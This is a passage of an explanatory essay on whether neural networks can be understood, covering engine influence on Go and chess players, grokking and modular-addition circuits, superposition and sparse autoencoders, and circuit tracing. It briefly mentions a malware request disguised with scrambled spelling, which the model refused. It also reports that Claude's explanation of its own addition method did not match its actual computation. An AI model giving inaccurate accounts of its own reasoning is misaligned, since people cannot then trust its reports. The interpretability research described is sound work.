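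Shin and colleagues therefore removed the moves that matched the program's choice and found that the quality of the rest had still risen sharply. They take this as a sign that players had learned something from the programs and not merely memorised their moves. This is the best evidence on the question, but removing the matches can make the other moves seem to improve when they haven't. Suppose half of a player's moves used to lose 4 percentage points each and the other half 1 point, for an average loss of 2.5. She then memorises the program's move in every position where she used to lose 4 points. Those moves are now removed as matches, so her average loss falls to 1 point, although she plays the remaining positions exactly as before.

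Professionals have probably learned more from chess programs than memorised openings, which run out after a few dozen moves. A player who has reviewed thousands of positions with a program is likely to have picked up some of its judgement, though this may be more like a feeling for which moves the program rates highly than a set of reasons the player could explain.

### Why did top chess players gain less?

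Bilalić and colleagues did a similar study of chess, using 11.6 million decisions by elite players. Their main group was the top 20 players from 1985 to 2021. The quality of play improved fairly steadily throughout. Only the youngest top players made a marked jump, in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet arrived. Engines with neural networks had no significant effect on the best players, "at least, not yet".

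Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had influenced him and that he had become "a very different player in terms of style". However, a change in style does not necessarily improve a player's moves.

The contrast with Go probably has more to do with timing than with how well people understood the networks. Chess professionals had been studying with engines stronger than themselves since the early 2000s, long before AlphaZero and Leela, while Go players had no superhuman engine until neural networks arrived. The chess data also end in 2021, a year after Stockfish added its network, and players who already choose good moves have little room to improve.

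Chess computers helped people improve long before the machines reached superhuman strength. Bilalić and colleagues cite research finding that in the 1980s, West German players, who could buy chess computers, improved more than Soviet players, who could not. Those computers were weaker than the masters of the time. They were useful mainly because they were always available for a game, and players could benefit from that without understanding why the computer made its moves.

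## Has any trained neural network been fully understood?

Nobody understands a chess network well enough to rewrite it as an ordinary program. The trained networks that come closest to being understood that well are tiny. They add two whole numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. Mathematicians call this addition modulo that number. Modulo 12, 10 + 3 is 1, just as three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock.

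### A very late improvement

Researchers became interested in these networks because of a discovery that Power, Burda and colleagues reported in *Grokking* (2022). The team trained small transformers to fill the gaps in tables of sums, quotients and other operations, mostly modulo 97. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4. An addition table modulo 97 has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries. The team trained the network on a random share of each table and tested it on the rest.

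Their most striking example was division. Modulo 7, 3 ÷ 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3. The network trained on half of the division table modulo 97. It got nearly all of those entries right within 1,000 training steps but took almost a million to do the same for the other half, with little sign of progress before step 100,000. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the ratio of these two times, here about 1,000, the grokking delay.

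A network can fit its training entries by storing each one separately, as a tablebase stores chess positions. But a stored list doesn't help with the missing entries, so by the end this network must have been using a more general method.

The delay depends on how much of the table the network trains on. When Power and colleagues trained networks on about 25 to 30 per cent of a table of permutations (ways of reordering five objects), removing 1 per cent of the data increased the typical time to success by 40 to 50 per cent. With much more data the delay disappears, as *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) notes for addition modulo 97. Networks trained on the formula *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* never got beyond memorising, even with 95 per cent of the table.

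Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network trained on addition and found that the numbers formed a circle. They did not work out what the successful networks were computing.

### Adding by turning

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) explained the circle in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it also added the other pairs correctly.

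They found that the network places each number *a* on a circle, at the angle *wa*. Here *w* is *k*/113 of a full turn, and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. The network stores the position as two numbers, cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). It then combines the positions of the two inputs using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*).

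A third identity gives a score for each possible answer *c*:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, and that happens only when *c* is the right answer.

For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2, because 9 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2. With *k* = 1, each step round the circle is 360° ÷ 7, or about 51.4°.

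| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| 4 | 205.7° | −0.90 | −0.43 |

The first two identities give

cosine of the sum = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22

sine of the sum = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97.

These are the coordinates of the number 2, at 102.9°. The third identity then gives the scores in the second column below. The third column shows the results of the same calculation with *k* = 2.

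| Answer | Score with *k* = 1 | Score with *k* = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to get the right answer, but adding the second increases its lead from 0.38 to 1.60. A wide lead matters more when the modulus is larger. Modulo 113 with *k* = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, so a tiny inaccuracy could put one of them ahead. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

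### Does the network really work this way?

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that the network's activations rose and fell regularly as the inputs increased, so they applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies played a noticeable part in how the network represented its inputs, and the later parts of the network used only five of those.

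They then compared the network's scores with the formula. A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in all 1.4 million scores. Of the network's 512 units, 433 mostly followed a single frequency. Replacing the outputs of those 433 units with simple formulas did not change the network's accuracy.

The strongest evidence comes from removing frequencies from the scores. Removing any one of the five made the network clearly worse, but removing everything except the five cut its error by 70 per cent. If the formula had been only a rough summary of some other procedure, removing the rest should have increased the error.

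The improvement also means that the formula and the network are not quite the same. The formula leaves out the other 5 per cent of the variation, which makes the network perform worse. Nanda and colleagues write that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm. That is a fair description of the procedure, but it somewhat overstates how completely they explain the network.

### Before the sudden improvement

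Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network using two measures. The restricted loss is the network's error when it can use only the five frequencies, so it falls as the algorithm forms. The excluded loss is the network's error on the training pairs when it can't use those frequencies, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

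| Phase | Passes through the training pairs | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | The network fitted the training pairs without the five frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, but the network still failed on new pairs |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers faded and the network began to get new pairs right |

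The algorithm had therefore been forming in the network for thousands of passes before the test results showed any sign of it, because the memorised answers were still interfering with the network's scores on new pairs.

Nanda and colleagues attribute both of the later phases to weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In their experiment the rule shrank weights by 0.1 per cent each time, so a weight that training did not otherwise change would halve in about 700 steps. Memorising thousands of pairs takes larger weights than the trigonometric method does. Once both methods can produce the right answers, weight decay gradually removes the memorised ones.

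Nobody could have used these measures to forecast the improvement, because calculating them requires the five frequencies of the finished network. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict when such a change will happen.

### Why does grokking happen?

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) develops this idea of a contest between a circuit that memorises and one that generalises. But the contest can't fully explain grokking. Nanda's networks did not grok without weight decay or something similar, yet Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step example.

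Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute grokking to the overall size of the weights. A network with large weights can fit its training data well and still do badly on new data, so it may stay in that state for a long time. They used this idea to produce grokking in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it in networks trained on tables like Power's. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking even in linear regression, which has no hidden units to form a circuit. Competing circuits may therefore explain grokking in modular addition but not in every case.

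*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a study of networks with 12,000 weights, reports that the random starting values and the computer's numerical precision can also affect whether a network groks. It reports that experiments with only one set of starting values have misled researchers. It also describes work from 2025 in which rounding errors stopped networks without weight decay from grokking. Weight decay may sometimes help just by keeping the numbers small enough to avoid these errors.

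*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) suggests that the algorithm is present very early. It describes networks trained on so many wrong answers that they never learned to add, and got only 0.40 per cent of sums right. The researchers read the position of each unit's wave from the weights and built a cleaned-up network with waves in the same positions, which got 95.8 per cent right. They conclude that grokking does not discover the algorithm but "sharpens one that was already there". The researchers supplied the shape of the waves themselves, so the improvement doesn't come entirely from what the original networks had learned. But wrong positions would have given wrong answers, so the original networks must have contained most of what was needed.

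None of this explains why training produces waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training need not find a method just because it solves the task, and that some earlier theory assumed the waves from the start. It tries to derive them from the training data and the first steps of gradient descent. Researchers understood what the finished network does several years before they could explain much about how training produces it.

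### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that a small change to the network can lead it to learn a different procedure. The paper calls Nanda's algorithm the Clock. The Clock needs to multiply numbers that depend on the two inputs, which attention in a transformer can do. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention to weight both inputs equally, the network still learned to add perfectly, but by a method they called the Pizza.

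The Pizza also places the inputs on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the halfway point lies in the direction 231.4°. Doubling that angle gives 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2.

The two methods differ in how far the right answer scores above the others. The halfway point between 5 and 4 is 0.90 from the centre of the circle. The sum 6 + 3 has the same answer, but 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other, so their halfway point is only 0.22 from the centre. The Pizza multiplies all its scores by this distance, so the right answer leads by 0.34 for 5 + 4 but only 0.08 for 6 + 3. With the Clock, it leads by 0.38 for both sums.

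Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the network with fixed attention. When they restricted it to one circle, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for 75 per cent. Its accuracy fell to 33 per cent, and it failed at particular distances between the inputs, as expected of the Pizza algorithm. The full network used several circles, so pairs of inputs that were nearly opposite on one circle were closer together on another.

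They then gradually varied the strength of the attention and found a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock, though some networks seemed to use both. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks, and 6 to 12 per cent of deeper ones, arranged their inputs in nearly perfect circles. Others used lines or complicated curves, which the team left for later study.

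### One algorithm or several?

Two papers from 2025 argue that these differences are mostly superficial. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares the networks to an old method based on the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose you know that a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder alone fits several numbers, but only 10 fits both.

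They argue that each frequency in a network narrows down the answer in a similar but less exact way. In the example of 5 + 4, the first frequency gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, and the second to 2, 5 and 6, so only 2 gets a positive score from both.

Their theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. For a reliable lead of a fraction *δ* of the maximum score, with probability *ρ*, it is enough to choose *m* frequencies at random, where

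*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2*ρ*)) / (ln(π/*δ*) − 1)

and *n* is the modulus. With *δ* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.5, this gives 4 frequencies for *n* = 113 and only 12 for *n* = 1,000,000. When the team trained networks with different moduli, the number of frequencies grew slowly in the way the theory predicts. Nanda's network, with its five frequencies, fits too.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues re-examined two networks that Zhong's team had published, one labelled Clock and one labelled Pizza. They looked at all the units with the same frequency together. If the Clock description were right, the numbers entering those units should place every pair of inputs on the edge of a circle. In both networks, the pairs instead filled a disc, as halfway points do. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory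 but does not arise naturally.

If so, part of the original explanation was wrong. The network still uses waves, and its final scores follow Nanda's formula closely, but it does not multiply sines and cosines where Nanda and colleagues thought it did. Their tests could not easily have detected this, because they mostly checked the units' outputs.

The case for a single algorithm is less complete. The two papers share their lead authors, and their theory assumes that each unit follows one wave. They also report an exception. A network that receives its inputs side by side, rather than added together, arranges the pairs on a doughnut shape. McCracken and colleagues describe their algorithm as a template that leaves room for different detailed procedures. One template can therefore cover all these networks without explaining exactly how a particular one gets from 5 and 4 to 2.

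### Understanding as a short proof

Each of these explanations looked convincing when it appeared, so researchers needed a stricter test than a good fit. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed asking how short a proof someone can give that the network gets at least a certain share of its answers right.

Anyone can prove a small network's accuracy without understanding it by running it on every input, but this takes a great deal of computation. Someone who knows how the network works can skip most of the cases, just as someone who knows why a rule of arithmetic holds doesn't have to test it on every number. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations a computer needs to carry it out. A proof based on an explanation of the network must assume the worst case for any part the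 explanation leaves out.

They tested this on 151 small networks that pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The network gives larger numbers more attention and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so with the numbers 12, 30, 31 and 7, about 77 per cent goes to 31 and nearly all the rest to 30.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
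|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's main parts separately and check simpler inputs | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use most of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof works because the network takes a weighted average, so if it is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the others. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it can guarantee by less than five percentage points. The third proof also uses the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number. It is even shorter, but can guarantee only 70 per cent accuracy for networks that are almost always right.

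The missing 30 points come partly from small irregularities in the weights. Suppose ten parts of a network can each shift a score by 0.1 in either direction. In practice the shifts largely cancel, and the total is usually about 0.3. If nobody knows why they cancel, the proof has to allow for a total shift of 1.0, so it cannot show that an answer leading by 0.8 will win, even though it does. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel.

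Proof length is therefore a demanding measure and sometimes an unfair one. A short proof with a good guarantee is strong evidence of understanding, but a weak guarantee may only mean that the mathematicians lack the right technique. Even a proof that counts as short may be too long for a person to follow, since two million operations are far outside Michie's human window.

The measure is more useful for comparing explanations of the same network. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended Nanda's algorithm from modular addition to permutations. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) studied networks trained on the same kind of task and described a different mechanism, based on sorting permutations into families. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned both explanations into proofs, found that neither fully explained the networks,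 and offered a third that gave shorter proofs and better guarantees.

### Opening the last black box

In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues applied the same test to modular addition. They pointed out that earlier researchers had described the inputs and outputs of the network's 512 units, but not how the units turn one into the other. Zhong's team had tried every input to show that the units double the angle. By the standard of proof length, such a check counts as no understanding of this step.

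Yip and colleagues found that the units work like the method of measuring the area under a curve by adding up many thin rectangles. Each unit has its own angle *φ*. It averages cos(*wa* + *φ*) and cos(*wb* + *φ*), replaces the average with 0 if it is negative, and multiplies the result by cos(*wc* + 2*φ*) to get its contribution to the score of answer *c*. Adding up the contributions of many units with evenly spread angles gives almost exactly the Pizza's score.

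Five units are enough for 5 + 4 modulo 7. The unit at 144°, for example, averages 0.75 and 0.98 to get 0.87.

| Unit's angle | Output | Added to the score of 1 | Added to the score of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 72° | 0.50 | −0.48 | −0.20 |
| 144° | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 216° | 0.04 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| 288° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.31 | 0.51 |

Every other answer also scores lower than the answer 2 does, and the same five units get all 49 sums modulo 7 right. No single unit determines the answer. The unit at 144° scores 1 slightly higher than 2, but the unit at 72° outweighs that difference.

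In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the sum over the real units differed from the exact area by only 3 to 5 per cent. But without running the network on every input, they could prove only that the error was at most 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the frequency. That is better than nothing, since an error bound of 100 per cent would be worthless. They attribute the gap to a mathematical difficulty, which is that errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel and they don't know an efficient way to calculate by how much.

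They also explained why the Clock formula fitted this network's scores better than the Pizza formula did (98 per cent of the variation against 86), even though the network had fixed attention and so should have been a Pizza. Most units carry a second, weaker wave with twice the frequency. This wave helps most when the inputs are nearly opposite, as 6 and 3 are, so it hides the Pizza's usual weakness. A network's scores can therefore look like those of one algorithm when most of its computation follows another.

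Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks that differed only in their random starting values and training pairs. In 100 of them, every unit used the same main frequency for its input and its output, as the explanation requires. Another 27 had fewer than ten exceptions among their 512 units. The explanation therefore describes most of these networks well, but anyone relying on it for a new network would have to check whether it holds.

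People can now explain the outputs of the best-studied networks in far more detail than those of any chess network. Predicting the effects of changes to these networks is a better test of understanding than predicting their outputs, which anyone who can add can do. The explanations allow good predictions of this kind. For example, someone who knows the five frequencies in Nanda's network can predict that removing frequency 14 will damage it and removing frequency 15 won't. A few of the trained networks discussed here are fully understood if that means knowing the main procedure well enough to write it down and run it by hand, but none are if it means leaving nothing unexplained.

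### Starting from known mathematics

Researchers could explain these networks because mathematicians had understood modular addition long before anyone trained a network to do it. Mathematicians routinely treat addition on a cycle as rotation around a circle, and they usually study it with the Fourier transform. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) describes the natural solution as transforming the inputs into waves, combining them and transforming back. The network's weights look like noise until they are transformed, after which nearly everything is concentrated at five or six frequencies.

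The researchers knew the mathematics, but that did not tell them the answer in advance. One of Nanda's colleagues first noticed the regular rise and fall by looking at the activations. Nobody had described the Pizza before Zhong's team found it in a network, and researchers took another year to recognise the rectangles. But in each case they recognised something from school or university mathematics, and they could check every idea against a complete table of right answers.

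*A Toy Model of Universality* calls Fourier transforms "elegant, but specific to the modular addition task". Even for networks trained on permutations, which mathematicians also understand thoroughly, researchers proposed three different explanations in less than two years. Chess has no complete table and no theory of what makes a middlegame position good. If a simple pattern is hidden in the weights of a chess network, nobody knows which transform would reveal it.

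## What makes large networks hard to comprehend?

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as Claude, take in text as tokens (words or parts of words) and predict the next token. People understand the small networks that add numbers more thoroughly than they understand any large language model.

Large networks are hard to comprehend because of their size, and because they store many concepts in the same units and run many partial procedures at once. Researchers also often find several explanations that fit the same network equally well.

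### Size

Deep Blue's evaluation function had 8,150 adjustable numbers. Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for anyone to download in July 2025, has about a trillion, called weights. At one number per second, a person could read all of Deep Blue's in under two and a half hours, but reading Kimi K2's would take more than 31,000 years.

A network's size makes it hard to understand when its weights do different jobs and each output depends on a great many of them. Size alone doesn't make a network incomprehensible. In theory, a network that adds modulo 1,000,000 needs only about 12 frequencies, so someone who understood a small network of this kind would understand most of the large one.

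In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, Gyges gives the example of a model writing a poem. Each word depends on every word of the request, the words of the poem so far, a small random factor and the model's weights. A computer can trace these influences, but Gyges notes that a summary of them is usually either uninformative or still too much to take in.

### More concepts than units

Large language models are hard to study partly because most of their units respond to a mixture of unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) attributes this mixing partly to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units.

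Suppose a layer with two units has to represent three concepts: chess, French and computer code. It could use these activations:

| Text | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| About chess | 1 | 0 |
| In French | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Computer code | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| About chess, in French | 0.5 | 0.87 |

On a graph, the first three rows are arrows from the centre, 120° apart. The last row is the sum of the chess and French arrows.

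A later layer can compute a score for each concept by multiplying the two activations by that concept's pair of numbers, adding the products and replacing a negative sum with 0. For the chess text, the score for chess is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The sum for French is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, so its score is 0. The score for code is also 0. Two units can therefore represent three concepts without error, as long as only one is present at a time.

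Neither unit has a single meaning. A value of −0.5 in the first unit could mean French or code, and only the sign of the second unit distinguishes them. Someone who tested the first unit on English chess books might call it the chess unit, then be puzzled when a French chess book produced only half the activation.

This arrangement makes the concepts interfere with each other. For the French chess text, the scores for chess and French are both about 0.5, half what they should be. If all three concepts are present, the arrows cancel out and the layer represents none of them. The arrangement is worthwhile only if the concepts rarely occur together, which is true of most pairs of topics in ordinary text.

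*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) shows this trade-off in tiny trained networks. When the features were nearly always present, a network with two units kept only the two most important. When the features were rare enough, it stored five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

### Separating the concepts

Researchers try to undo superposition with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the first one's activations. It has many more units than the layer under study, and researchers call these units features. It works out how active each feature is, then tries to rebuild the original activations from the features alone. Training minimises

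rebuilding error + *λ* × total activity of the features.

The second term pushes the autoencoder to use only a few features for each input, and the researchers set its strength by choosing *λ*. In the example above, an autoencoder with three features could recover the chess, French and code arrows. The features would have no labels, so the researchers would name each one by looking at the texts that activated it most strongly.

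Researchers can test a feature's name by changing the feature. Gyges describes the best-known case, a feature in Claude that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, fixed this feature at a high value, the model talked about the bridge whether or not it made sense to. In chess networks, features are also easier to interpret than single units, and players rated them much higher for consistency.

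But the researchers also choose how many features the autoencoder has, which affects what the features mean. Suppose it has a fourth feature, whose arrow is the one for French chess texts, and suppose a feature switches on only if its score is above 0.6. For a French chess text, the new feature scores 1 and rebuilds the activations exactly. The chess and French features each score 0.5, so they stay off. The chess feature now switches on for chess texts *except* French ones, a concept nobody would have looked for.

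Ameisen and colleagues describe the same problem in real models, where researchers can end up with a feature for American cities other than New York and Los Angeles. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, completed with the word "during". They expected to find a feature for saying "during", but no feature was active on all twelve. Features became narrower as the researchers trained larger sets of them.

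Some of the activity doesn't fit into any feature. Ameisen and colleagues used a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates what a layer does to its input instead of rebuilding the activations. Even with 30 million features, their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. They call what it misses "dark matter". In one test they asked the model to write malware, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, but the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the request because the transcoder had missed almost everything relevant.

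### Tracing one answer

Knowing what the features stand for doesn't explain how the model gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers published circuit tracing, a method for following the steps in between. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

They first replaced part of the model with the transcoder. The replaced layers process each token separately, while attention, which moves information between tokens, stayed as it was. For each prompt they then added a correction for everything the transcoder missed, so that the substitute gave exactly the same output as the original. This let them calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one:

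contribution = activity of the earlier feature × weight between the two.

Each feature's input is a sum of contributions, and each contribution is an activity multiplied by a weight. For example, a feature with an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5. Because the contributions add up this way, researchers can start from the answer and work backwards. They draw the result as a diagram called an attribution graph.

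When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. To check this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on features for California. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, and also a successful prediction of what a change to the model would do.

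The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas, so the model was both working out the answer and using a shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues found several such paths in almost every prompt they studied. An explanation that describes one path can be correct and still leave out much of what produced the answer.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. A program removes the less important parts, and the researchers then group similar features by hand. Ameisen and colleagues show what this simplification loses for a prompt in which the model completes an acronym. They use a completeness score, which is the share of the important inputs that the remaining features account for.

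| Items left in the graph | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A diagram with 27 items is fairly easy to study, but it leaves out more than 40 per cent. Michie's human window applies here too, because more complete explanations are harder to remember and use.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Addition is the clearest example of several partial procedures producing one answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along at least two paths at once. One used the rough size of the numbers, combining "near 36" and "near 60" to get "near 92". The other used only the last digits, and had in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Neither path gives the answer alone, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

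The model needs features for particular pairs of digits because a single unit cannot detect a sum such as 5 directly from the digits. A unit adds up its inputs and switches on if the total is high enough. If it switched on for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it would also have to switch on for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which is 5. This is because the second two pairs use the same four inputs as the first two, so their combined total is just as high. The model therefore has to recognise pairs such as "6 and 9" first, and can then group the pairs that give the same result.

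Ameisen and colleagues tested the explanation by suppressing some of the features it described. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 is 12, but the model answered 91. The researchers understood the procedure well enough to predict which digit would change, but not always its new value.

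When they asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the graph for the same prompt contained the two paths and no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process. If so, its explanations may not match its method, and researchers need to examine the model itself to find out how it adds.

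The same features were also active in text where few people would have guessed that the model was adding. The feature for "6 and 9", for example, was active in a list of scientific references, just before the model predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 and 9", the predicted year changed to 1998.

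Addition should be an easy case, since the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when each feature was active. But when they had only examples of ordinary text to go on, they mislabelled many features. For instance, they thought the feature for "6 and 9" was for sums ending in 5. Such mistakes are probably more common with vaguer concepts, for which no one can run every case.

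Ameisen and colleagues discuss another account of how language models add. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent numbers partly by their positions on circles, as in the Clock algorithm for modular addition. The two accounts overlap, because a number's last digit is its position on a circle with ten places. But some of the features Anthropic found, such as one for numbers beginning with 95, don't fit on any circle.

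### How much does tracing explain?

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, judging for themselves what was satisfying. They add that even in the successful cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues used a stricter measure on a smaller model with 18 layers. They ran their substitute without the corrections and counted how often it predicted the same next token as the original. With 10 million features, the two matched half the time. The test excluded easy tokens by using only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence.

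The method often fails because it takes attention as given. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year the Second World War ended and offered three answers, including (B) 1945. The model chose (B). The graph showed that the model had taken the letter from the right place in the question, but not how it had found that place, because that happened in the attention layers, which the graph doesn't explain.

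When the method works, a trained researcher can usually see the overall picture for one token within one or two hours, though follow-up experiments take longer. Someone also has to train millions of features beforehand. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) reduced this work for others by making the method available for several models that anyone can download. But one or two hours per token is far too slow for a model that writes thousands of tokens a minute.

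### Several explanations of one network

When a graph fits a model's answer and passes some tests, a different explanation might do so equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in networks so small that they could try nearly every explanation. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

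There is more than one way to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. A program could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could also check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. Both methods always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ, so it makes sense to ask which one the network uses.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that could do the task with everything else removed. They could interpret the units in each circuit as logical steps in an average of about 536 consistent ways, for a total of more than 45,000 interpretations.

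A single unit can be interpreted in two ways. Suppose it outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are 1. If a researcher counts any output above 0.2 as "on", the unit detects that at least one input is 1. If she counts only outputs above 0.7, it detects that both are. Nothing in the unit's behaviour shows which interpretation is right.

The researchers also started with two possible algorithms and searched the network for each. They found both, in a total of 159 places. In another experiment, they increased the size of each hidden layer from two units to five, and the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000.

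These numbers probably exaggerate the problem. A network with two inputs that are each 0 or 1 has only four cases to handle, so many explanations will fit. Many of the circuits also overlap, and a part that can do the task alone may not be the part that the full network uses. The number of explanations also fell when the researchers trained one network on up to four tasks at once, and language models have far more than four tasks. But nobody has shown that the problem disappears in larger networks, and Méloux and colleagues still had more than one explanation when they always preferred the smallest circuit.

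### Different circuits, same computation?

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for the problem in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to copy from earlier in the text, for example by predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers used an automatic method that removes a connection if the output hardly changes without it. They ran it separately on common tokens, rare tokens and several groups in between, and obtained 75 circuits.

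Circuits found with one group of tokens also worked on the others, although the circuits for rare tokens were larger and contained different connections. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Even repeated runs with the same group of tokens gave different circuits. The differences therefore don't show that the models copy rare words in a different way.

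Networks often have two routes for the same information. A method that removes parts of a network can remove either route, as long as it keeps the other, and a small accident decides which one it removes. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes models with several independent groups of components that do the same thing, and others in which the remaining parts took over when researchers switched one off. So a researcher who switches off a component and sees no change can't conclude that the model wasn't using it.

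So two circuits that look like rival explanations can describe the same computation, but they don't always. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that different reasonable choices in the analysis produced different circuits, and that these were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of units in language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. The researchers also reached completely different conclusions about the same units when they switched them off by setting them to zero than when they gave them values from other inputs.

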